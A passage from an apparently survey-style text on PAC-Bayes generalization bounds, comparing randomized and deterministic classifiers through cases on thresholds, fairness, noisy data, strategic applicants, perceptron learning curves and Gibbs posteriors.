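A margin bound counts training examples below a threshold, and gradient descent cannot minimise such a count. Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead work directly with a smooth loss. They define the Jensen gap as the loss at the centre minus the average loss over the posterior. Write J for its expected value on new data and Ĵ for its average on the sample. Then

L(w̄) = L̂(w̄) + ( E_ρ[L(w)] − E_ρ[L̂(w)] ) + ( J − Ĵ ).

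This is an identity and does not assume convexity. A PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the first bracket. The second is exactly the change in risk from replacing the randomized predictor with its centre.

Carrying the bound to the fixed predictor adds only the difference between the gap on new data and the gap on the sample, so a large gap does not loosen the bound if it is equally large on both. Larsen and Schalburg's proof benefits from the same kind of cancellation. For a centre chosen in advance, J − Ĵ is the error of an ordinary sample average, so it shrinks like 1/√n even if the noise σ stays constant.

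Because the learner chooses the centre after seeing the data, the bound has to hold for all centres at once. Lemire Paquin and colleagues consider all centres within a distance R of zero and control the class of Jensen gaps by its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random signs. With Gaussian noise, the added terms are

2c·(Rσ/√n)·√(β²J_S + ℓ²H_S) + 8σ²B·√( 2 ln(8/δ)/n ).

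Here ℓ bounds the slope of the loss, β bounds how fast that slope changes, σ²B bounds the size of the Jensen gap, and c is a constant. J_S and H_S measure how sensitive the outputs are to the weights, through their first and second derivatives. If these quantities stay bounded, both terms shrink at the rate 1/√n. For fixed σ, the total excess over the centre's training loss then also falls at that rate, rather than at the n^(−1/3) rate of the convex argument.

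In the linear example, let the weight vector w now have length 10, with R = 10, σ = 1 and the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^(y(w·x))). If every score y(w·x) is 2, the training loss is 0.119. Their theorem for linear predictors with a bounded loss adds 0.056 for the divergence and confidence, plus 0.027 and 0.012 for the move to the centre. The expected sigmoid loss is therefore at most 0.215. With a million examples, the three additions fall to 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001.

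This gives a weak bound on the error rate. The 0-1 loss can be twice the sigmoid loss, so 10,000 examples give a bound of 0.43, compared with 0.085 from the margin argument at the same length. The method is better suited to problems where the smooth loss is itself the quantity of interest, such as regression. It does not apply to networks whose units have a kink, such as the common ReLU, which outputs the positive part of its input.

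Since the method already uses Rademacher complexity, one could instead apply that tool directly to the loss of the fixed predictor, without using a randomized one. Lemire Paquin and colleagues compare the two approaches for linear classifiers. Their bound is tighter than the direct one for moderate R and comparable for large R, and a version with the inverse kl divergence stayed tighter throughout their test on images of handwritten digits. For nonlinear networks, the sensitivity terms require a maximum over all centres in the ball, which is hard to compute. For erf networks, they substitute the largest values seen during training, so the resulting numbers are estimates of the bound and not certificates.

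## Constructed cases in which randomized and deterministic rules part

Explicit examples can settle which kind of rule is better where upper bounds on risk can't, and there are examples favouring each kind. On one very easy problem, simple deterministic learners succeed, but no PAC-Bayes bound can prove it. On several other problems, a randomized rule beats every deterministic rule.

### An easy problem without a PAC-Bayes guarantee

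Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to N. The threshold rule h_k labels x negative if x ≤ k and positive otherwise. Suppose one of these rules labels all the data correctly, and the learner outputs any threshold that fits the sample. The learned rule's risk exceeds ε only if some interval next to the true threshold has probability above ε but contains no training example. With n training examples, this happens with probability at most 2(1 − ε)^n. With 19 examples, the risk is therefore at most 1/4 with 99% confidence, however large N is.

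Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, showed that PAC-Bayes bounds cannot deliver such a guarantee. Fix n, N and a number γ between 0 and 1. Their theorem states that for every learning algorithm there is a distribution, with labels given by a threshold, such that for every prior π, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, the posterior ρ satisfies

KL(ρ‖π) = Ω̃( (γ²/n²)·log(Φ/n) ) or E_ρ[L(h)] > 1/2 − γ − n/Φ,

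where Φ = log^(n)(N) / (10n/γ)^(3n).

Here log^(n) is the logarithm applied n times, and Ω̃ denotes a lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. For fixed n and γ, Φ grows without limit as N grows. So if every natural number is a possible input, then for any algorithm and any number B there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the divergence exceeds B or the Gibbs risk exceeds 1/4.

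In this statement the prior is chosen last, so even a prior tailored to the true distribution does not help. An algorithm that keeps its Gibbs risk below 1/4 with 99% confidence must have an arbitrarily large divergence on at least 5% of samples.

### Why every prior fails

The proof has to construct a separate hard distribution for each algorithm because no single distribution is hard for all of them. If the learner knows how the inputs are distributed, it can choose a grid of about 1/ε thresholds that approximates all the others. A uniform prior over the grid then gives a divergence of only about ln(1/ε).

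One example is a learner whose posterior is uniform over all thresholds that fit the sample. If the inputs are spread evenly from 1 to N, a uniform prior gives a divergence of roughly ln n, which is harmless. Suppose instead that the inputs are the powers 100, 100², …, 100^M, all equally likely, with the true threshold in the middle. If x₊ is the smallest positive example, at least 99% of the thresholds that fit the sample lie between x₊/100 and x₊, so nearly all the posterior's weight falls into one gap between neighbouring powers. Depending on the sample, this can be any of roughly M/n gaps. No prior can give much weight to all of them, so the divergence is typically at least about ln(M/n), which grows without limit as M does, even though the learner's risk stays near 1/n.

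For an arbitrary algorithm, Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics concerned with regular patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. They find a large set of inputs on which the algorithm's predictions depend almost entirely on the order and labels of the examples, and hardly at all on their positions. The hard distribution is uniform on this set, with the true threshold in the middle.

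An accurate randomized rule must output "positive" with probability near 0 on the far left and near 1 on the far right. On the regular set this probability can change appreciably only at training examples, so it must jump by about 1/n or more at one of them. If that example moves between its two neighbours, the jump moves with it and the other predictions stay almost the same. Varying the example's position therefore gives a large family of posteriors that differ in where they jump. Livni and Moran prove that, for any given prior, the divergence between the prior and a randomly chosen member of this family is large with probability at least 1/4. Their proof uses several independent draws from the posterior, which together locate the jump, whereas draws from the prior rarely do.

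They call the theorem's weak dependence on N its biggest caveat. Even for n = 2 and γ = 1/4, Φ exceeds 1 only when log log N exceeds 80⁶, about 260 billion. Real inputs have limited precision. For 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all thresholds gives a KL term of ln 2⁶⁴, about 44. With 1,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem then bounds the risk by 0.050. This is more than ten times the 0.004 given by the direct argument above, but far from vacuous.

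Randomized rules can also predict thresholds accurately despite the theorem, as the learner with the uniform posterior does. But a certificate based on the divergence of that posterior from a prior fixed before the sample fails to guarantee this accuracy.

### Replies to the threshold result

According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), reviewers objected that the paper analysed a PAC-Bayes bound far from the tightest, and that classification on a line has little practical interest. Livni and Moran replied that the kl form can fail too, and that the result covers every class that contains the thresholds, such as linear classifiers in any dimension. Both replies are sound, because the theorem concerns the divergence itself and every standard PAC-Bayes bound grows with it.

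A more constructive reply is to change what the prior may depend on. In *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021) imagine a second "ghost" sample of the same size and pair each training example with a ghost example. The prior may depend on all n pairs, but not on which member of each pair is the training example. By symmetry, either member is equally likely to be the training example, which is enough for the proof.

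Under this rule, the divergence for thresholds is small. Let the learner place its threshold at the largest negative training example, or at zero if there is none. Its output is always zero or one of the 2n inputs in the pairs, so a uniform prior over these 2n + 1 values gives a divergence of ln(2n + 1). For 1,000 examples this is 7.6, whatever the value of N. Nobody has to collect the ghost sample, because the divergence does not depend on it. For a class of VC dimension d, Grünwald and colleagues obtain a divergence of at most d·log(2n) for a suitable learner that minimises training error. When some hypothesis in the class is perfect, the resulting bound shrinks in proportion to the divergence divided by n, up to slowly growing factors. The learner can be deterministic, since it has at most 2^n possible outputs once the pairs are fixed. Alquier considers that these conditional bounds solve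 the problem.

Information-theoretic bounds had the same difficulty. They limit the average generalization gap by the mutual information between the sample and the learner's output, that is, how much the output reveals about the sample. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) notes that, for thresholds on m points, every algorithm has some distribution on which either its risk is large or this information grows with m. Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced *conditional* mutual information, which is always finite. It treats the pairs of examples as known and measures only what the output reveals about which member of each pair was used for training. Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that, for VC classes, some learner that always outputs a member of the class has conditional mutual information at most proportional to d, without the factor log n.

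### A fairness constraint

The Gibbs risk is linear, so some member of any mixture is at least as accurate as the mixture. Randomization can still help if the learner has objectives other than risk, the data come from more than one distribution, or the distribution changes in response to the rule.

*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example with two groups, A and D, and two possible inputs. The rule must accept the same fraction of each group (demographic parity).

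| Group and input | Share of population | Positive labels among them | Randomized rule accepts | Contribution to its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, x₁ | 1/2 | 3/4 | half | 1/4 |
| D, x₁ | 1/4 | 1/2 | all | 1/8 |
| D, x₂ | 1/4 | none | none | 0 |

Everyone in group A has the same input, so a deterministic rule accepts all of them or none. To accept both groups at the same rate, it must do the same in group D. Half of the population has a positive label, so either choice has error 1/2. The randomized rule accepts half of each group and has error 3/8. Without the equal-rate constraint, the lowest possible error is 1/4.

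The randomized rule is an equal mixture of two deterministic rules that differ only on group A. Because error is linear in the mixture, at least one of the two must have error no higher than the mixture's 3/8. The rule that accepts all of A has error 1/4, but it accepts only half of D, so the constraint excludes it while allowing the mixture.

Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the most accurate rule under demographic parity ranks the inputs within each group by their probability of a positive label and accepts the same top fraction of each group. It needs to randomize on at most one input value per group, where the cut-off falls inside a block of identical cases. They prove a similar result for equal false positive rates. If no single input has positive probability, a deterministic rule can accept exactly the right fraction, so randomizing has no advantage. Their results assume that the distribution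 is known and don't cover how to learn such a rule from a sample.

### Corrupted training data

Single inputs with high probability also matter when an adversary can tamper with the training data. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) describes a construction by Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz in which two candidate targets agree everywhere except on one input x*, which has probability 2η. The adversary can corrupt a fraction η of the sample, which is enough to relabel half of the copies of x*, so the learner sees as many positive as negative labels there whichever target is correct. A deterministic rule has to choose one label for x*, so it has risk 2η under one of the targets, while a rule that flips a fair coin at x* has risk η under both.

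For either target alone, some deterministic rule has zero risk. But the target is unknown, and the goal is to keep the larger of the two risks low. This maximum is not linear in the posterior.

Blanc determined the lowest risk that a learner can guarantee under several kinds of data corruption, up to an excess that goes to zero as the sample grows. Under "malicious" noise, an adversary supplies each example with probability η. Under "nasty" noise, the adversary sees the whole clean sample before choosing which fraction η of the examples to replace.

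| Corruption | Best deterministic risk | Best randomized risk | Both at η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | half of that | 11.1% and 5.6% |
| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 2η | 3η/2 | 20% and 15% |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |
| Labels only | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |

The figures measure risk against the uncorrupted target. In the last row, if the aim is to predict the corrupted labels, ordinary minimisation of training error already achieves about η. The optimal randomized rules cannot, in general, be mixtures of hypotheses from the original class. Blanc's learner for malicious noise draws at random from majority votes, each over up to seven hypotheses.

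### People who respond to the rule

In strategic classification, people learn the rule and may change their features, at a cost, before they are classified. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, consider a population in which half have feature 1 and are unqualified, and half have feature 2 and are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to everyone, and changing from feature 1 to feature 2 costs 0.5 without making anyone more qualified.

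If the published rule accepts only feature 2, everyone with feature 1 moves to feature 2 and the rule accepts everybody. Its accuracy is then 0.5, and no other deterministic rule does better. A randomized rule can always accept feature 2 and accept feature 1 half the time. Moving then gains 0.5 and costs 0.5, so nobody moves, and the accuracy is 0.75. This rule is an equal mixture of "accept everyone" and "accept only feature 2", each of which has an accuracy of 0.5 when published alone. The mixture's risk is not the average of its members' risks because the data depend on which rule is published.

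A more accurate rule can impose costs on applicants. In a second example, a third of the population has each of the features 1, 2 and 3, and those with 2 or 3 are qualified. Moving between 1 and 2 is free, while moving from either to 3 costs 0.9. Under a rule that accepts people with features 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 1, people at 2 move to 3 and those at 1 stay. The rule's accuracy is 0.97, compared with at most 0.67 for a deterministic rule, but the qualified people at 2 each incur a cost of 0.9. Braverman and Garg measure a rule's efficiency by subtracting such costs from its accuracy, which gives 0.67 here, the same as for accepting everyone.

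Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of costs, some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to move, because the probability of acceptance never rises by more than the cost of moving. However, the decision-maker must commit to this rule. In the first example, once nobody has moved, rejecting everyone with feature 1 would give perfect accuracy. If applicants expect this, they move, and accuracy falls back to 0.5. Braverman and Garg show that no randomized rule that beats every deterministic one is stable without commitment. They also note that the law may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features. The model has only one feature, so it shows that randomization can help but not how often it does.

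The decision-maker can also announce the two rules and, after the deadline, choose one for all applicants by a single coin flip. Nobody moves, and applicants with identical features get the same result. The expected accuracy is still 0.75, but the actual accuracy is either 0.5 or 1.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial attacker changes an input slightly to cause a mistake, without weighing the effort involved. Suppose the attacker can move an input to a or b, and that one rule errs only at a while another errs only at b. The attack always succeeds against either rule alone. If the defender chooses between the rules by coin flip after the attacker has moved, the attack succeeds half the time. But a third rule that is right at both a and b would do better than the coin flip. Whether randomization helps therefore depends on which deterministic rules are available.

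Randomization does not help against an attacker when there are two labels and no restriction on the rules. Let f(x) be the probability that a randomized rule outputs label 1 on x, and suppose the attacker knows f but not the draw. For an input with true label 1, the best attack makes f as small as possible. If the smallest value is m, the randomized rule errs with probability 1 − m. Now suppose a single number r is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and consider the fixed rule that outputs 1 wherever f(x) ≥ r. The same attack succeeds against this rule if m < r, which also has probability 1 − m. The argument for label 0 is analogous. Averaged over r, the fixed rules have the same risk under attack as the randomized rule, so at least one of them is no worse.

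The same argument fails for strategic applicants because a fixed threshold changes their incentives. In the two-feature example, a threshold that rejects feature 1 raises the gain from moving from 0.5 to 1.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives a general procedure for derandomizing a robust classifier while preserving its robustness. In experiments on an existing defence that filters images through random projections, the procedure also made the model more robust to various attacks. Randomness may therefore help construct a good rule for adversarial inputs without being needed when the rule is used.

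### Replacing the coin with a fixed rule

When no input is very common, a fixed rule can imitate a randomized one by making its random choices once and keeping them. Blanc notes that this preserves the improved risks under corrupted data, so common inputs are the only obstacle in that setting. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction for nasty noise with a known input distribution. It keeps the guarantee η + ε when the inputs are Gaussian, when they follow any isotropic log-concave distribution (a family of single-peaked distributions, scaled to equal variance in every direction), or when they are uniform on strings of enough bits.

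The construction divides the input space into regions of probability at most 1/M, where M is 2·ln(2/δ)/ε² rounded up. It independently draws one hypothesis from the learned mixture for each region and uses it for every input there. The risk of the resulting rule is a sum of small independent terms, and the mean of this sum is the risk of the randomized rule. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sum exceeds its mean by more than ε/2 with probability at most δ/2. For ε = δ = 0.05, M is 2,952, and the strings need at least 12 bits. This is consistent with the deterministic limit of 2η, which relies on an input with probability 2η.

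Finding a deterministic rule that exactly matches the acceptance rate of a randomized one can be computationally hard. Suppose the randomized rule accepts each of a finite number of inputs with probability 1/2. A deterministic rule with the same acceptance rate has to divide the inputs into two sets of equal total probability. Deciding whether such a division exists is the partition problem, which is NP-complete.

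A deterministic rule can match a randomized one approximately more easily than exactly. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) analyse a method that Cotter and colleagues proposed in 2019. The method sorts inputs into buckets, uses a hash function to assign each bucket a pseudo-random threshold, and accepts x if f(x) is at least its bucket's threshold. If the hash function has k possible values, the expected acceptance rate is within 1/k of the original rate. The variance of the acceptance rate is at most the probability of the largest bucket times the average of f(x)(1 − f(x)), plus 1/k. For a randomized rule that accepts everyone with probability 1/2, 10,000 equally likely buckets give a standard deviation of about half a percentage point if k is very large. If half the population falls into one bucket, the standard deviation can reach 35 points.

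A drawback of hashing is that similar people in different buckets receive unrelated thresholds. Two applicants who each had a 50% chance under the randomized rule get different decisions about half the time, and the difference is permanent. Wu and colleagues prove that a randomized rule can treat similar inputs almost identically while its hashed version treats every pair about as unequally as randomly assigned labels would. Hashing also weakens the protection against repeated attempts. A spammer gains nothing by resending the same message to a fixed rule, but a small edit may move the message to a bucket with a different threshold.

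Using one random threshold for everyone avoids this problem. Two inputs then get different decisions with probability |f(x) − f(x′)|, so the rule treats similar inputs as similarly as the original classifier does. But the acceptance rate becomes much less reliable. If f is 1/2 everywhere, then once the threshold is drawn, the rule accepts everyone or no one. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that hashes similar inputs to the same value with high probability. It keeps the overall rates close to the original and only slightly weakens the similar treatment, but it requires a similarity measure suited to the task.

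None of these methods helps when a large group of people has identical features, as in the fairness example. A rule that uses only those features must then either randomize or give up exact parity.

### Certificates for fairness

A classifier that is fair on its training sample may be unfair on new data, so Bastian and colleagues derive PAC-Bayes bounds on the absolute difference between two groups' risks. With a suitable loss, this difference measures violations of demographic parity or of other criteria, such as equal rates of correct acceptance.

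For the randomized classifier, they apply the kl theorem to each group separately to get upper and lower limits on both risks. They then subtract each group's lower limit from the other group's upper limit, and the larger result is the certificate for the difference in risk. Suppose each group has 5,000 examples and an empirical Gibbs risk of 0.05, the divergence is 200 and δ is 0.05. The limits for each group are then about 0.010 and 0.138, so the certificate is 0.128, even though the empirical risks are equal. An earlier bound by Oneto and colleagues, which uses the square-root form, gives 0.289.

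A fair randomized rule can have an unfair majority vote. In the example with groups A and D, the vote is tied for everyone in A, so any way of breaking the tie accepts all of A or none of it, while the vote accepts exactly half of D. Doubling the Gibbs risk does not certify the vote's fairness either, because it gives only an upper bound on the vote's risk, and bounding a difference also requires a lower bound. Bastian and colleagues instead use Leblanc and Germain's exact relation between the two risks, which can give both bounds. Their learning algorithm minimises a weighted combination of the bounds on risk and unfairness, so the classifier comes with certificates for both.

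## Exact calculations when the source of the data is known

PAC-Bayes bounds hold for every data distribution, so they can be far above the true error for any particular one. If the process that generates the data is known, one can calculate the error itself. Most such calculations assume a correct prior, meaning that the target rule is drawn at random from the learner's prior π. The resulting error rates are averages over targets as well as samples.

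### One draw against the vote

Suppose the labels contain no noise. After n examples, the Bayesian posterior is the prior restricted to the version space, the set of hypotheses that fit every example. If the prior is correct, the posterior is also the distribution of the target given the data, so if it gives one of two labels probability p on a new input, that label is correct with probability p.

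The randomized rule errs when its draw and the target give different labels, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The vote chooses the more probable label and errs with probability min(p, 1 − p). For p = 0.9, the two error rates are 0.18 and 0.10. For p = 0.6, they are 0.48 and 0.40. The ratio is always 2·max(p, 1 − p), which lies between 1 and 2. Averaging over inputs gives the comparison that Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, derived:

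L(MV) ≤ G ≤ 2·L(MV).

The general bound L(MV) ≤ 2G allows the vote's error to be up to twice that of the randomized rule. When the prior is correct, no rule has a lower average error than the vote, and the randomized rule's average error is at most twice the vote's. This also holds for more than two labels, where the randomized rule errs with probability one minus the sum of the squared label probabilities.

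The error rates can be calculated by hand for thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 when the target threshold and the inputs are uniformly distributed. After n examples, the posterior is uniform over the gap between the largest negative and the smallest positive example. If the gap has length g, a random threshold in it errs with probability g/3 on average, while the majority vote is equivalent to a threshold at the midpoint and errs with probability g/4 on average. The average gap is 2/(n + 2), so with 98 examples the average error rates are 0.67% and 0.50%.

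Haussler and colleagues also relate errors to information. If one of the two possible labels has probability p, observing the label gives H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits on average. The chance that a classifier drawn from the posterior mispredicts the label, 2p(1 − p), is at most half of this number. Over all the examples, the labels give at most the information needed to identify the target, which is log₂1,000, or about 10 bits, for 1,000 equally likely targets. A learner that updates its posterior and draws a new classifier after every example therefore makes at most about 5 mistakes on average, however many examples it sees, and the vote makes no more.

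For any class of VC dimension d, any correct prior and any input distribution, they bound the error on the nth example by d/n for the vote and 2d/n for the randomized rule. They conjecture that both bounds can be halved. For thresholds, which have VC dimension 1, the vote's error is very close to the conjectured limit of 1/(2n).

### The perceptron with a random teacher

The perceptron, a linear classifier that outputs the sign of w·x, is the standard model for exact learning curves. A "teacher" vector v, drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions, labels random inputs from the same sphere. The posterior is uniform over the unit vectors that classify all n examples correctly. Györgyi and Tishby calculated the error of a classifier drawn at random from this posterior in 1990, and Opper and Haussler calculated the error of the posterior's majority vote in 1991.

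Two vectors at an angle θ classify a fraction θ/π of the inputs differently, so a vector whose overlap (cosine) with the teacher is R misclassifies an input with probability arccos(R)/π. In high dimensions, almost all pairs of posterior draws have the same overlap q. The teacher is distributed like one more draw, so q is also the overlap between a draw and the teacher.

The average of many draws has squared length q and inner product q with the teacher. Its cosine with the teacher is therefore q/√q = √q. On almost every input, this averaged vector gives the same label as the vote, as *Generalizing with perceptrons in case of structured phase- and pattern-spaces* explains. The two error rates are thus

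G = arccos(q)/π and L(MV) = arccos(√q)/π.

The remaining unknown is q, which depends on α = n/d, the number of examples per dimension. In the form that Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon (1997), in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, give for the vote, the equation is equivalent to

q/√(1 − q) = (α/π)·∫ φ(t)·e^(−qt²/2) / F̄(√q·t) dt,

where φ is the standard normal density, F̄ is its upper tail and t runs over all real numbers. Choosing q and solving for α gives points on both curves.

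| Examples per dimension | Overlap q | Error of one draw | Error of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.50 | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 3.99 | 0.90 | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| 13.8 | 0.99 | 4.5% | 3.2% |

As α grows, q approaches 1 and the integral approaches 2.264. The error of the vote then tends to 1/(2.264α), or 0.442/α, and the error of a single draw tends to √2 times that, or 0.625/α. These agree with the published constants. The ratio of √2 is well below the maximum of 2. In *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991), Opper and Haussler found that the ratio also tends to √2 when the training examples are noisy.

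The averaged vector is a single fixed perceptron, so in this model derandomization lowers the error by almost 30%. The maximum-margin perceptron, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples, has an error of about 0.5005/α, between the other two. Buhot and colleagues trained a single perceptron by gradient descent on a cost function designed to reach the vote's error. Their simulations, extrapolated to infinite dimension, agreed with the theory. Surprisingly, the best perceptron lies close to the boundary of the version space, where some training examples are almost on the dividing line.

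A PAC-Bayes bound is much larger than the true error here. For 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 examples, the same theory predicts that the version space fills about e^(−4,780) of the sphere, so the divergence from the uniform prior is about 4,780. With no training errors and δ = 0.05, the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem bounds the Gibbs risk by 4.7%, while the true value is 0.62%. Doubling this bound gives 9.3% for the vote, whose true error is 0.44%.

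The original calculations used the replica method of statistical physics, which is not rigorous. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017), Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues later proved formulas for the optimal error in a broad family of models with random inputs. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) gives the perceptron's optimal error in the same arccosine form.

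### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Under a correct prior, the target has the same distribution as a draw from the posterior, so a draw disagrees with the target as often, on average, as it disagrees with a second independent draw. At an input where the posterior gives probability p to one of the two labels, both probabilities are 2p(1 − p). The expected disagreement D therefore equals the Gibbs risk G, and a learner could estimate G from unlabelled inputs alone.

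With two labels, the tandem bound and the C-bound are lower than twice the Gibbs risk G only if the disagreement D is greater than G. Under a correct prior, D is not greater than G, so neither bound improves on 2G, even though the vote's risk is at most G.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, tested the equality on neural networks. Nakkiran and Bansal had observed in 2020 that two networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as each errs. Jiang and colleagues found nearly the same for networks trained on the same data with different random seeds, where one might expect much less disagreement. The averages below come from 100 ResNet18 networks, each trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. The last column gives a calibration error that bounds the gap between the disagreement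 and error rates.

| What differs between the runs | Test error | Disagreement | Gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and initial weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| Data only | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.013 | 0.049 |
| Initial weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.030 | 0.098 |
| Order of the data only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.033 | 0.101 |

When the networks are trained on the same data, disagreement underestimates the error by about a tenth. The equality holds only on average over inputs. The disagreement rate is higher than the error rate on many individual inputs and lower on many others.

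These networks are not draws from a Bayesian posterior, so a correct prior cannot explain the result. Jiang and colleagues prove that a weaker condition, calibration, is enough. An ensemble is calibrated if, among all the cases in which it gives some label a share q of its votes, that label is correct a fraction q of the time. With two labels, two draws disagree with probability 2q(1 − q) on the inputs where the first label has share q. A single draw errs with probability 1 − q on the fraction q of these inputs where the first label is correct, and with probability q on the rest, so its total error is also 2q(1 − q). By the same calculation, the comparison between the vote and the randomized rule also holds for any calibrated ensemble with two labels.

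Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that calibration is hard to verify without labels. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) call the approach circular because anyone with enough labels to check calibration could measure the error directly. They also give a shorter proof, in which expected disagreement is the error rate that the ensemble's own probabilities predict.

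Kirsch and Gal then trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. Calibration worsened as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. A user would most want an error estimate in these conditions. Yet the actual gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and the error rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the estimate worked better than the calibration bound can explain. The bound also doesn't explain why, in the results of Jiang and colleagues, a single pair of networks usually gives a good estimate although the calibration error of a two-network ensemble is above 0.4.

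Results are mixed when the test data differ in style from the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four image styles and tested them on the other three. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, the equality held approximately except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

### When the prior is wrong

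A wrong prior can make the posterior probabilities differ from the true frequencies. Let p be the posterior probability of label A on a group of inputs, and let a be the fraction of those inputs whose correct label is A. The randomized rule errs with probability p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a, while the disagreement is still 2p(1 − p).

| Share p | True fraction a | Error of one draw | Error of the vote | Disagreement |
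|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.304 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Only the first row satisfies the correct-prior relations. In the second, the posterior is overconfident and disagreement reflects almost none of the error. In the third, the posterior is underconfident and the randomized rule has eight times the error of the vote. In the last row, whose probabilities come from an example by Kirsch and Gal, the vote has a higher error than the randomized rule.

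Some guarantees still hold if the prior gives the true target f a positive weight π(f) and the labels contain no noise. Let χ be the fraction of the version space, weighted by the prior, that predicts the next label correctly. The randomized rule errs with probability 1 − χ, and the label then multiplies the version space's prior weight by χ. This weight never falls below π(f), because the target always stays in the version space. Since 1 − χ ≤ ln(1/χ), the rule's expected total number of mistakes is at most ln(1/π(f)). The vote errs only when χ ≤ 1/2, so each of its mistakes at least halves the weight, and it makes at most log₂(1/π(f)) mistakes.

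For a target with prior weight 1/1,000, these limits are 6.9 mistakes for the randomized rule and about 10 for the vote. They hold for every such target and every sequence of inputs, whereas the limit of 5 for both rules was an average over targets drawn from a correct prior. Haussler and colleagues bounded the error on a single new example in terms of the VC dimension, and with a wrong prior their limit for the vote is also higher, at twice the limit for the randomized rule.

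### An exact formula for the Gibbs posterior

One exact result needs neither a correct prior nor noise-free labels. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, consider the Gibbs posterior with parameter λ. They prove that its expected generalization gap is

E[L(h)] − E[L̂(h)] = I_SKL(h; S)/λ.

Here S is the sample, and I_SKL is the symmetrized KL information. This is the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the joint distribution of the hypothesis and the sample and the product of their marginal distributions.

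To prove this, we average the logarithm of the posterior, ln π(h) − λL̂(h) − ln Z, first over samples and hypotheses drawn from their posteriors, then over samples paired with hypotheses that come from other, independent samples. The first average minus the second is I_SKL. The prior and Z terms have the same average in both cases, so they cancel. A hypothesis from an independent sample has an average loss on S equal to its true risk, so the remaining difference is λ times the generalization gap.

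The formula implies that the expected gap is never negative. It also implies that training on a mixture of data sources gives a gap at least as large as the average gap from training on each source separately. However, I_SKL depends on the distribution of the sample, so a learner who does not know the source cannot compute it or use the formula to certify the gap.

A simple example shows what happens at low temperature (large λ). The label is a fair coin flip, one hypothesis always predicts heads, the other always predicts tails, and the training set is a single flip. The posterior gives the hypothesis that fits the flip probability s = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)). Its expected training error is 1 − s and its true error is 1/2, so the gap is s − 1/2. Direct calculation gives I_SKL = λ(s − 1/2), as the formula requires. As λ grows, I_SKL grows without bound, but the gap tends to 1/2. In this limit the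 Gibbs posterior minimises training error, and earlier upper bounds of order λ/n become vacuous.

The gap can be small even at low temperature. The noise-free perceptron is the limit of infinite λ, and its gap is only about 0.625/α. The right temperature depends on the noise. If labels flip with a known probability η and the prior is correct, the Bayesian posterior is the Gibbs posterior with λ = n·ln((1 − η)/η), so for η = 10% each additional training mistake divides a hypothesis's weight by 9. If λ is much larger than this and a single hypothesis makes the fewest training mistakes, two draws almost never disagree, whatever that hypothesis's error.

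### The geometry of the low-loss region

For models with many parameters, exact curves are rarely available. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, instead bound the average risk of the Gibbs posterior by a quantity that depends on the shape of the low-loss region through the real log canonical threshold, r. Roughly, the prior probability of parameters whose risk is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^r, apart from logarithmic factors.

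Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. If the excess risk is a² + b², the parameters with excess risk below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so r = 1. If the excess risk is (ab)², it is zero along both axes, and the area of the region below ε is proportional to √ε·ln(1/ε), so r = 1/2. In an ordinary model with d parameters and a single, well-curved minimum, r is d/2. Flat directions lower r, often substantially in models with more parameters than the data can determine.

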